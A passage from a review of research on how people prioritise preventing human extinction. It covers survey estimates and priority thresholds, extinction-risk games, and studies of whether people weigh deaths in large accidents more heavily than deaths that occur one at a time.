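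Participants also disagreed widely about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, the largest of the eight, compared with about 2.29 if everyone had ranked it at random. Answers can only be more spread out than that if they cluster towards the ends of the scale, so many people probably put extinction at or near the top while an even larger group put it near the bottom. Few may have ranked it in the middle, where the average falls.

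### How likely would extinction have to be?

People might give extinction a low rank because they think it won't happen. So Coleman and colleagues asked participants how likely extinction is this century, or in the next 100 years, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the very highest priority. The table gives the median answers, using only the control groups from the two experiments, Studies 3 and 4.

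| Study | Participants | Date | Estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 185 Americans | July 2022 | 5% | 30% |
| 1b | 143 Chinese | February 2023 | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | 251 Americans | March 2024 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 1,000 Americans | January 2023 | – | 20% |
| 4 | 568 Americans | March 2023 | 12% | 22% |

(The participant numbers for Studies 3 and 4 include the groups that received an intervention.)

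These estimates are not low. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median estimate was 6% for this century. The public and the experts seem to differ more about how much priority the risk deserves than about how large it is, since many experts would make prevention a top priority at a far lower probability.

In the United States, 71% of Study 1a participants put the likelihood of extinction below the threshold at which they said preventing it should come first. Yet 63% of the same sample agreed that preventing it should come first, so at least a third must have given both answers.

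The researchers had expected lower estimates in China because they thought people there might worry less about technology and be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was three times the American one, but neither the estimates nor the thresholds differed significantly between the countries. The samples were small, so the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers also excluded 59 of 202 recruits in China for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the United States. The safest conclusion is that both countries showed the same general pattern of a substantial estimate and a much higher threshold.

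### What a 30% threshold implies

Suppose that priority should be proportional to expected deaths, and that a threat certain to kill everyone in a city of one million would just qualify as the world's highest priority. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so a 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%) chance of extinction should also qualify. A threshold of 30% is 2,400 times as high. A 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, so someone who followed this rule with a 30% threshold for extinction would not give top priority to a disaster certain to kill two billion people.

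An extinction premium makes the threshold even more puzzling. If the end of humanity is as bad as another eight billion deaths, a 15% chance of extinction is as bad as a 30% chance would be without the premium, so the threshold should fall by half.

But expected deaths are the wrong quantity if people are thinking about what money can achieve. What matters then is how many deaths a programme would prevent. Let p be the chance of extinction, r the fraction of that chance that the programme would remove, and B the number of lives the same money would save elsewhere. If we count only deaths, extinction should come first when

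p × r × 8 billion > B

At the 30% threshold, the number of lives the alternative would have to save to be as good, B, is 2.4 billion × r, where r is the share of the extinction risk that the programme removes. If the programme removed a tenth of the risk, the alternative would have to save 240 million lives, and it is hard to think of one that could. If it removed a thousandth, the alternative would have to save 2.4 million, which a large health programme might manage. Someone who thinks extinction would be an enormous loss could therefore still have a high threshold because they doubt that anyone can do much to prevent it.

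In Study 1a, 92% of participants said humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, and in Study 4, 67% leaned towards agreeing that society could meaningfully reduce it this century. Participants saw governments as the most capable of reducing the risk and ordinary citizens as the least. But "slightly" could mean a reduction of a tenth or a thousandth. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people might think the possible reduction is too small to justify heavy investment, or doubt that anyone can identify the right actions.

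The phrase "very highest priority" may also have raised the threshold. Someone could want far more spending on preventing extinction at a 5% chance and still reserve that phrase for an emergency in which everything else has to wait. People may also feel that they owe more to people suffering now than to people who might die in a future catastrophe, regardless of how the expected deaths compare. Coleman and colleagues say they didn't examine this possibility rigorously.

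### Changing the threshold without changing the priority

If people set their priorities by comparing a risk's estimated likelihood with a threshold, lowering the threshold should raise the priority. Coleman and colleagues tested this in Study 3. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the very highest priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. The other half answered only the extinction question.

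The median threshold for extinction was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among those who had first thought about the city. Both groups then compared extinction with healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on scales from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction). The averages were 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the group that had thought about the city, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25).

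The researchers take this as some evidence that people don't form their priorities by comparing estimates with thresholds. This evidence is fairly weak, because the intervention changed that comparison for few people. The share with a threshold above their estimate fell by about 12 percentage points, from 75% to 63%. If crossing the threshold had moved each of those people a full point towards preventing extinction, the group's average would have risen by only 0.12. That is close to the increase the researchers observed and too small to detect reliably with 1,000 participants.

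In Study 4's more ambitious intervention, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. In one example, preparing for a volcanic eruption was justified because it could kill thousands of people, even though it was unlikely. 85% of participants solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told participants to apply the same reasoning to extinction.

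The training barely changed people's thresholds or priorities. The median threshold was 20% with training and 22% without it, and the average priority scores were −0.69 and −0.68. But the training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so the share of people with a threshold above their estimate rose from 61% to 77%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The training may have made people more careful with probabilities, or the examples of unlikely disasters may have led them to think of extinction as another one.

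The control groups give some reason to doubt that people's priorities are as fixed as Coleman and colleagues suggest. The control group in Study 3 leaned on average towards preventing extinction (+0.54), while the one in Study 4, two months later, leaned towards the current issues (−0.68). Both groups were Americans from the same survey platform, and both compared extinction with the same five issues. The gap between their averages is about twelve times the difference between the two groups in Study 3. One possible reason is that participants in Study 3 had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened, while those in Study 4 had just estimated how likely extinction was. If so, priorities respond to what people have in mind, even though neither intervention changed them.

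### Do people mean these percentages literally?

Asking a single question about a city halved the median threshold, and a short training session more than halved the median estimate. People who had already worked out what they thought about extinction would not have changed their answers so easily. Many probably came up with a number on the spot, based on whatever they had just read.

Their estimates also varied widely. In Study 1a the median was 5% but the mean was 20.1%, because a minority gave very high figures. Some of them may have expected extinction, and others may have chosen something like 50% because they had no idea. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Coleman and colleagues cite an older survey in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction. This is compatible with a median of 5%, since people can think extinction will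 most likely come later and still see some chance of it this century. But a newspaper could use the 3.1% figure to report that almost nobody expects extinction soon, or the 5% median to report widespread alarm.

How people live can suggest whether they mean what they say about the end of the world. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) discusses an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay, and the essay concludes that they didn't really believe the end was coming.

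This is a good argument against taking a confident prediction literally, but a weak one against a 5% estimate. A 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 each year. Someone who fully believed that estimate would still have good reason to keep saving for retirement.

The percentages are probably best treated as rough. Most people seem not to consider extinction far-fetched, but they would want it to look considerably more likely before putting its prevention above everything else. The ratio of 30% to 5% doesn't support much more than that, and it would be a mistake to calculate an extinction premium from it.

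### Expecting the end of the world

Priorities may also depend on how people imagine the world ending. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

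This is much more pessimistic than a median estimate of 5% for the next 100 years, but the questions differ, and the 28.9% is not an estimate of how many people expect extinction. Billet told the broadcaster DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the destruction of the Earth, the collapse of civilization, or a transformation that might lead to utopia. Coleman and colleagues ruled out most of these meanings in Study 2 by specifying that "no human being will ever live anymore".

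Billet and colleagues measured five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much personal influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Each participant then read about one kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological), rated how severe it was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they supported extreme action against it. Felton quotes the paper's list of extreme actions: devoting 10% of US GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

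The median participant in Study 1a wanted to spend 11% of world income on preventing extinction, which is more than the share of GDP that Billet and colleagues classed with martial law and revolution. Either people are far more willing to make sacrifices than governments realize, or 11% just seemed like a reasonable number on a scale from 0 to 100. The second explanation is more likely, given how low similar participants ranked extinction in Study 2.

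*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near saw global risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action. These patterns remained after controlling for traits such as neuroticism and political conservatism. They are correlations, so an unmeasured trait could produce both the beliefs and the responses.

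The result most relevant to extinction is that people who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk, which makes sense if they expected something better to follow. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to view the end more positively, and many of them saw it as a step towards a better state. To them, the end of the world might not mean losing a valuable future, so a question about extinction can show whether they give extra priority to preventing it only if the question makes clear that nothing comes afterwards.

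Puzzlingly, people with a positive view also gave more support to extreme action against the risks. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking didn't account for this. It may be because the list of extreme actions mixes prevention with upheaval. Someone who looks forward to a new order might favor overthrowing the government whether or not it reduced any risk. Separate results for spending, martial law and revolution would help to test this.

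### Paying to avoid extinction in a game

Survey participants lose nothing by answering carelessly, so some psychologists have designed games in which players can lose small amounts of real money. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants play 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction". A player who goes extinct loses their whole accumulated bonus and can't earn any more. Before each draw, players can pay to reduce the risk, and every £0.02 halves it.

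The best strategy depends on how much a player stands to lose, including future earnings. Suppose this is £2. At a 10% risk, the first halving lowers the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, which is worth 10p. The second is worth 5p, the third 2.5p and the fourth 1.25p. Each halving costs 2p, so the player should buy three. They should buy two at a 5% risk and one at 2.5%, which leaves a 1.25% risk in every case.

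Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, as would a player who paid to halve the risk twice in every round, whatever its size. They also failed to adjust their spending properly during the game, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

A similar pattern appeared in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, in which 2,072 participants divided resources among several threats to humanity and gave too little to those it was least likely to survive. Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance is the product of the separate chances. If it has a 90% chance of surviving one threat and a 50% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 45%. Adding 10 percentage points to the first chance raises this to 50%, but adding them to the second raises it to 54%. If people generally respond too weakly to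 the size of a risk, it is less surprising that changes in estimates and thresholds had so little effect on priorities in Coleman and colleagues' experiments.

Another game comes closer to isolating the loss of the future. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, had 157 participants choose 100 times between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning 1p, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of extinction. In the Lose version, extinction wiped out past earnings and prevented future ones. In the Keep version, it only prevented future earnings.

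In the Keep version, the risky lottery pays 4.25p more per round on average but carries a 5% chance of losing all later earnings. The gamble is worth taking once those earnings fall below 85p (4.25p divided by 0.05), which happens after round 56. Players did gamble more towards the end, but many started too early. At round 50, when the safe choice was still better, an estimated 47% chose the risky lottery. In the Lose version only 10% did, and choices overall were close to the best strategy. People evidently understood that losing all their earnings was worse than losing only future ones. *Decision making under extinction risk*, a later paper with three experiments, also found that participants somewhat neglected what they could have earned later.

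This resembles the neglect of humanity's long-term future, but only in part. The future in the game is the player's own, so protecting it requires prudence but not concern for anyone else. Its exact monetary value is also known, so the researchers can calculate the best strategy. People disagree about what humanity's future is worth, and no such calculation can settle the question. Players also live on after extinction in the game. In Maier and colleagues' game, a mushroom cloud replaced the picture of a piggy bank, and players had to sit through the remaining rounds without earning anything.

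A closer analogy would pass the later earnings on to other participants, who would receive nothing if an earlier player went extinct. Each player would then decide how much of their own bonus to give up for strangers who came after them. But those strangers would exist whatever the player did, so the game still couldn't measure how much people care whether future generations are born at all.

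## Do people value preventing a death more when many would die together?

Extinction would kill everyone together, and people might mind that separately from the loss of humanity's future. A *multiple-fatality premium* is the extra value someone places on preventing a death because it would occur in an accident that kills many. With a premium of 50%, preventing one accident that kills 100 people is worth as much as preventing 150 accidents that kill one person each. If most people had such a premium, some of their apparent special aversion to extinction would be an aversion to large accidents in general.

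Regulators have often assumed that the public is especially averse to accidents that kill many people at once. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept far more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones (quoted by Rheinberger and Treich). Several European countries limit how often accidents of each size may happen. A limit is neutral about scale if accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often, and it reflects a strong aversion to large accidents if they may happen only a hundredth as often. Swiss agencies give extra weight to large tolls by scoring N deaths as N^α, with α above 1, which is the function d^γ in different notation, as Rheinberger and Bründl explain in *Standing in the Shoes of Hazard Managers* (2008).

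The public doesn't seem to share this attitude. In their review of the research, Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion (a preference for the risk whose possible death tolls vary less) than for it. They class 13 of the 19 results on risks to life in their table as catastrophe acceptance, three as aversion and three as mixed.

That count is only a rough guide, because the questions varied widely and some were poor tests of attitudes to scale. In one experiment in the table, Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who each had a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer could give everyone a low dose of serum, cutting each person's risk to 10%, or give half of them a high dose, cutting their risk to 5% and leaving the others at 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose to give everyone the low dose.

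Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the difference is tiny, since both options have 10 expected deaths and the standard deviation is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. Participants were surely thinking instead about the half of the islanders who would get no serum.

### One large accident or many small ones

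Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. According to Rheinberger and Treich, more than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though the other option came with a 10% reduction in expected deaths. If the students had placed extra value on preventing deaths that occur together, they should have leaned toward reducing the 300-death accidents.

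In a study of safety on the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people how far they agreed that "25-30 deaths in a single Underground accident is worse than" the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, and Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. The 67% figure may be too high, since someone who thinks the two are equally bad should also disagree with the statement. When the same people then considered how to spend a fixed safety budget, only 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

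This question is also useful because the deaths are certain and about equal in number in both options, which differ only in whether people die in the same accident. In the students' question, the large accidents were also rarer, so a preference for preventing small ones could have come from concern about how often accidents happen.

Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, put a similar choice to 453 members of the Swedish public and 194 administrators in fire and rescue services. Both groups imagined being policy-makers choosing between two projects that would save the same number of lives, one by preventing many small accidents and the other by preventing a single large one. Among the public, the most common answer was to prevent the small accidents, though many people thought the projects were equally good. Roughly 40%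 of the administrators chose each project and 20% were indifferent.

Carlsson and colleagues suggest no single reason why officials and the public would differ here. The administrators were better educated on average and more likely to be men, but they also worked for organizations that have to respond to large accidents. Only a third of the public sample returned the questionnaire, compared with 59% of the administrators, so people with an unusual interest in safety may have influenced the public result more.

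None of these questions measures how much more people would give up to prevent one kind of death than another. In *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) examined this with two British surveys, one face-to-face and one online. Respondents did not place a significantly higher value on preventing a death in a rail accident with many victims than in one with a single victim. The surveys could have missed a small premium, but their results matched closely overall, which makes a large one less likely.

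People given a plain choice between preventing large accidents and preventing small ones usually choose the small ones or have no preference. But all of these answers are hypothetical, and Rheinberger and Treich warn that most people have no experience of making safety decisions for a whole society. Researchers also usually told participants to ignore the cost of prevention. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong public preference for preventing large accidents than for a strong preference for preventing small ones.

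### French officials and Japanese households

The three results that Rheinberger and Treich classify as catastrophe aversion come from very different studies. In the oldest, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face a separate 1% chance of dying. Of the 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice, which guarantees exactly one death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 participants preferred to let everyone take the risk. Separate 1% risks carry about a 26% chance that two or more people die but almost no chance of a large disaster, so both results provide little evidence about how people judge mass death.

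The French study deserves more weight. *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards* (Hubert, Barny and Moatti, 1991) surveyed 23 people responsible for industrial safety around Lyon. The sample was small, but it included most of the area's decision-makers. The respondents considered a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 10 people, then gave the probabilities at which an accident killing 100 or 1,000 would be just as bad.

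Someone who cares only about expected deaths would say 1 in 100 for the accident that kills 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the one that kills 1,000, because all three risks then have one expected death. Someone with a γ of 2 would say 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, because both risks then have the same score as the original, 0.1 × 10² = 10. The officials' answers showed that they were strongly averse to catastrophes.

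Officials may have good reasons for this that are unrelated to how bad each death is. A disaster with 1,000 deaths can overwhelm a city's hospitals and emergency services, and safety officials will have to answer for it. Rheinberger and Treich similarly caution that these officials may have considered constraints beyond those in the question.

Other experts have given different answers. *Risk preferences regarding multiple fatalities* (Abrahamsson and Tehler, 2006) studied 87 people in Sweden with training or experience in risk and crisis management. Most were catastrophe-accepting for death tolls of up to 1,000. The Swedish administrators had no clear preference. The French result doesn't seem to be the usual view of people who work in safety. It could reflect the Lyon officials' particular responsibilities or the difficulty of choosing matching probabilities.

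The most striking evidence for a premium comes from Japan. *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay* (Itaoka, Saito and colleagues, 2006) analysed 639 people's choices between programmes to reduce deaths from nuclear disasters and from the routine air pollution of fossil-fuel power stations. The programmes would raise each household's taxes by different amounts, so the researchers could work out how much people would pay to prevent each kind of death.

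The figure was more than 30,000 yen a year per household for an expected death in a nuclear disaster, and about 500 yen for one from routine pollution. This roughly 60-fold difference would be an enormous multiple-fatality premium if it were due to many people dying together.

But some participants first chose between programmes to deal with unnamed sources of risk, one causing disasters and the other routine deaths. The researchers had raised the risk of disaster and lowered the routine toll so that the two had equal expected deaths. The premium then disappeared:

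| | Nuclear power and fossil fuels | Unnamed sources, equal expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 30 in 1 million | 50 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected disaster deaths per year | 0.12 | 100 |
| Routine deaths per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Value of preventing an expected disaster death | Over 30,000 yen | 291 yen |
| Value of preventing a routine death | About 500 yen | 433 yen |

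The hypothetical disaster was five times as deadly as the nuclear one, so any premium for deaths that happen together should have been at least as large in the second column. Itaoka and colleagues conclude that people judged roughly by expected deaths when a disaster was fairly likely, but looked only at the possible death toll when the probability was tiny. They think this is partly because people struggle to understand chances of a few in a million.

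The total amounts people would pay show the same pattern. The best nuclear programme the design allowed would have cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 30 to 5 in a million and its death toll from 4,000 to 1,000. It would have prevented 0.115 expected deaths a year and was worth an estimated 3,600 yen to each household. The best programme for the unnamed disaster would have prevented 19 expected deaths and was worth about 5,500 yen. So people were willing to pay about one and a half times as much to prevent 165 times as many expected deaths.

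The value per death in the nuclear case is huge mainly because a moderate sum of money is divided by a tiny number of expected deaths. The researchers call some of the values of a statistical life implied by their results "generally unreliable" for policy.

A similar problem appeared much earlier in British research on road safety. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a 1982 national survey that asked people how much they would pay for two different reductions in their own risk of death. Excluding those who would pay nothing, more than a third gave the same amount for both reductions in each of the two main questions. When payments barely depend on the size of the reduction, researchers can make the value per death prevented almost as large as they like by asking about a smaller reduction.

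Another Japanese result is better evidence for a premium. Near the start of the survey, Itaoka and colleagues asked people whether they would rather prevent routine deaths or the same number of deaths in disasters. About half had no preference, but two-thirds of the others wanted to prevent the disaster deaths. This is close to the opposite of the London result, and suggests that some people care more about deaths that happen together. However, the question didn't measure how much more they care, and participants had just read several pages about disasters, which may have affected their answers.

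### Dread, control and blame

A nuclear disaster differs from air pollution in more than the number of people who die at once. It is unfamiliar, people can do little to protect themselves from it, and it can contaminate land for decades. When Itaoka and colleagues asked about the most important concerns with nuclear power, 62% of participants chose the environment and 48% chose effects on future generations, compared with 43% who chose the number of lives lost in an accident. Some of the money people offered for nuclear safety may have been to protect the environment and future generations.

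Rheinberger and Treich think feelings such as dread help explain why the Japanese study found aversion to large accidents while studies of road accidents found the opposite. Driving is an everyday activity over which people have some control. If researchers compare a dreaded hazard that kills many people at once with a familiar one that kills people separately, they can easily mistake the effect of dread for an effect of many people dying together.

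The Japanese researchers expected the word "nuclear" to raise the amounts people would pay but found no significant effect, which counts somewhat against dread as the explanation. However, their estimates ranged from a 74% decrease to a 43% increase depending on which groups they compared, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. When participants considered the real risks without the names of the energy sources, the value they placed on preventing disaster deaths was not clearly different from zero.

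Research on British railways separates these influences more successfully. Jones-Lee and Loomes found that people would value safety on the Underground substantially more than safety on the roads. The difference seemed to come entirely from control, voluntariness and responsibility. Underground passengers have to trust someone else with their safety, whereas drivers can slow down. None of the difference seemed to come from concern about large accidents, even though a train can carry hundreds of people and a car only a few.

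Covey and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the number of victims within rail accidents, as well as who was at fault. The number of people who died in the accident made no significant difference to how much people valued preventing a death. People placed more value on preventing a death caused by a failure of the rail system than on preventing the death of an adult who had behaved irresponsibly, and the gap was smaller if the irresponsible person was a child.

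Blame also explains much of a preference for preventing rail deaths reported in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a set of studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In one study, participants gave rail deaths clear priority over the deaths of car users, but the researchers had described the drivers as mainly to blame for their own deaths and the rail passengers as blameless. Their statistical model predicted that if the car users were blameless too, people would value preventing a rail death only 1.16 times as much as preventing a road death.

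To measure dread itself, Chilton and colleagues ran small group sessions with 78 people in four British cities. Participants first compared pairs of unnamed causes of death, knowing only how likely they were to die from each. They said which risk they would rather see increase by a small amount, such as 10 in 50 million, and how large that increase would have to be before they switched to the other risk. They then repeated the comparisons with the causes named.

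If someone thinks an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in a train accident is as bad as an extra 30 in 50 million chance of dying in a car accident, they give the train risk three times the weight. Any difference between their answers when the causes are named and when they aren't shows how they feel about the cause, apart from how likely it is.

People dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places. Murder and drowning usually kill one person at a time, so people can dread a death that isn't part of a mass disaster. Pedestrian accidents caused little or no dread, and the results for car accidents, accidents at home and hazardous factories were mixed.

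Even so, Chilton and colleagues recommended the same value for every death prevented, £1.38 million in 2004 prices. People gave less weight to reducing risks that were already low, and the dreaded causes tended to be unlikely, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same could happen in studies that find no premium for preventing many deaths at once. If the hazard that kills more people at once is also much less likely, a preference for preventing it could be offset by a lack of interest in unlikely risks. The most useful comparisons keep the hazard and the expected number of deaths the same and change only how many people die together.

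Surveys about extinction face the same difficulty. Extinction would involve the same number of deaths and the same loss of the future whether a nuclear war or an asteroid caused it. If people would pay more to prevent extinction from a nuclear war, the difference would have to come from something else, such as dread, blame, or beliefs about which risk is easier to reduce.

### Turning choices into an exponent

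Some researchers go further than asking which accident people would prevent, and estimate γ, the exponent in the function d^γ that sets how fast badness grows with the death toll. To see how this works, suppose that an official can protect only one of two roads. On the first road, one person dies in an accident every year. On the second, an accident kills six people once every T years. If badness follows the function, the two roads score

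first road: 1 × 1^γ = 1 per year

second road: (1/T) × 6^γ per year

Someone who cares only about expected deaths is indifferent when T is 6. Suppose instead that a person is indifferent when the second accident happens every 4.5 years. Then 6^γ = 4.5, so γ = ln 4.5 / ln 6, or about 0.84. This person treats six deaths in one accident as equivalent to 4.5 deaths in separate accidents.

In most experiments, participants choose repeatedly between options that combine different frequencies and death tolls, rather than stating a point of indifference. Researchers assume that people usually choose to prevent the risk that seems worse to them, and do so more reliably when it seems much worse. The researchers then find the value of γ that makes the observed choices most probable.

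Rheinberger and Bründl asked 450 laypeople to make three such choices between roads at risk of avalanches. On average, their answers implied an exponent below 1, contrary to the Swiss agencies' policy. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) reports two tasks with up to 100 possible deaths, in which neither laypeople nor hazard experts were averse to large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich report an estimate of γ = 0.84 for a choice experiment on road deaths in this work.

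Abrahamsson and Tehler used a different technique. They asked people to adjust the death tolls in pairs of gambles until the gambles seemed equally bad. Each answer is used in the next question, producing a series of tolls equally spaced in badness. Someone who counts every death equally might give 100, 200 and 300. Someone with a γ of 0.5 might give 100, 400 and 900, because the square roots of these numbers are 10, 20 and 30. Widening gaps mean that each further death adds less badness. The researchers don't have to assume a particular curve in advance, although they can fit one afterwards.

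### From road accidents to extinction

At γ = 0.84, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100^0.84, or about 48, single deaths. Each death in the large accident counts about half as much as a death on its own, which is the reverse of a multiple-fatality premium. If the same curve held up to the world's population of about 8.3 billion, extinction would be as bad as about 215 million single deaths. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so this equals about three and a half years of ordinary deaths, if each counted as a single-death accident.

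Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, and the experiment is not good evidence for it. Participants considered between one and six deaths a year, so even the figure for 100 deaths goes well beyond what they were asked about. When the estimate is extended to 8.3 billion deaths, small errors in γ produce enormous errors in the result, as the following table shows. Each entry is the number of single deaths that would be equally bad.

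| γ | 6 deaths together | 100 deaths together | 8.3 billion deaths together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.2 | 40 | 86 million |
| 0.84 | 4.5 | 48 | 215 million |
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 63 | 846 million |
| 1.00 | 6.0 | 100 | 8.3 billion |
| 1.10 | 7.2 | 158 | 81 billion |

Someone who thinks six deaths together are as bad as 4.2 single deaths is hard to tell apart from someone who puts the figure at 5, yet their exponents imply values for extinction that differ by a factor of ten. The exponent, γ, may also change as the toll rises. A person might care less about each further death in a road accident but more about each further death in a disaster that threatens to destroy their country, and no single γ could describe both.

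Participants in the experiments also judge which risk an official should reduce, which isn't quite the same as judging how bad each outcome would be. Someone might want to protect the road with frequent accidents because those seem easier to prevent, and still think that six deaths together are as bad as six deaths apart. The estimated exponent would then be below 1 even though the person counted every death equally.

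More fundamentally, none of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's review covers human extinction. Most involve fewer than 1,000 people, and the rest of humanity survives all of these accidents. Any extra badness that arises only when nobody is left is separate from γ, so these estimates can't measure it.

The exponent affects how easily Schubert and colleagues' question can detect an extinction premium. With a γ of 0.84 instead of 1, a respondent in their control version needs a premium of about 66% of the badness of everyone's death, rather than 60%, to find extinction uniquely bad. If the public does give less weight to deaths in large disasters, the experiment will have missed slightly more people with large premiums.

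The rare study that goes far beyond ordinary accidents is Sunstein's question about three problems with 200 expected deaths each. If badness follows the function, their ranking depends entirely on γ. The table shows how badly each problem scores:

| Problem | γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million chance of 200 million deaths | 9 | 200 | 1,352 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 77 | 200 | 364 |
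| 200 certain deaths | 86 | 200 | 340 |

Sunstein would give the first problem priority but worried that people would put it last. Rheinberger and Treich's review classes the result as catastrophe acceptance, which fits that worry. The review does not report the number of participants or the share who chose each ranking, so readers cannot tell whether this was a narrow majority or nearly everyone.

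The ranking is also hard to interpret because people may treat a one in a million chance as zero. They would then rank the first problem last, however bad they thought 200 million deaths would be. The Japanese participants seem to have made the opposite mistake, ignoring how small the probability was and considering only the death toll. The same attitude to large disasters can therefore look like strong acceptance or strong aversion, depending on which mistake people make.

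A question with larger probabilities would show more about how people weigh deaths on this scale. For instance, people could choose between 100 million certain deaths and a 50% chance of 200 million, and nobody could dismiss either risk as too unlikely to matter. Their answers still wouldn't measure how much extra weight people give to extinction, since more than 97% of the world's people would survive even the worst outcome.

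## Why do many people prefer the risk that could kill more people at once?

In surveys about accidents, people choose the option with the wider range of possible death tolls more often than they avoid it. They may have good reasons, but reasons that make sense for a plane crash may not apply to human extinction.

Two hypothetical threats to humanity illustrate the choice. The *certain loss* would kill a tenth of the world's people, chosen at random. The *all-or-nothing threat* has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of killing nobody. Under either threat, each person has a 10% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is about 830 million. Someone who prefers the all-or-nothing threat accepts a 10% chance of extinction in return for a 90% chance that everybody lives.

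### Sharing a risk equally

Rheinberger and Treich suggest that a dislike of inequality may be the most important reason people prefer the risk that could kill more people at once. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Keeney showed that wanting people to share a risk equally conflicts with wanting to avoid large death tolls.

Suppose one safety policy would leave Anna with a 20% chance of dying and Ben with none, while another would give each of them an independent 10% chance.

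| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 20%, Ben 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Anna 10%, Ben 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Equal risks add a 1% chance that both die, so anyone who prefers them is accepting a wider spread. If f(1) is the badness of one death and f(2) the badness of two, the policies score

unequal risks: 0.2 × f(1)

equal risks: 0.18 × f(1) + 0.01 × f(2)

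Equal risks score better only if f(2) is less than 2 × f(1), meaning two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Keeney proved that for larger groups too, if badness depends only on the number of deaths and equal risks are always better, each further death must add less badness than the one before. If badness follows the curve d^γ, γ must be below 1.

This seems to fit Keller and Sarin's experiment, in which all but one participant shared the serum equally among the islanders. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and Rheinberger and Treich report that the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

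The two options have almost the same spread of possible death tolls. Even at a γ of 2, equal doses score only about 0.2% worse, so someone strongly averse to large tolls would still choose them if they cared even slightly about fairness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how bad people think large death tolls are. Keeney's proof connects fairness to views on large tolls only if fairness matters solely through the number of deaths, and most people probably value it separately.

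The conflict also depends on the risks being independent. A coin toss could decide whether Anna or Ben faces the 20% risk. Before the toss, each would have a 10% chance of dying, and they could not both die. The health officer could likewise toss a coin to decide which half of the islanders gets all the serum, though the participants didn't have that option.

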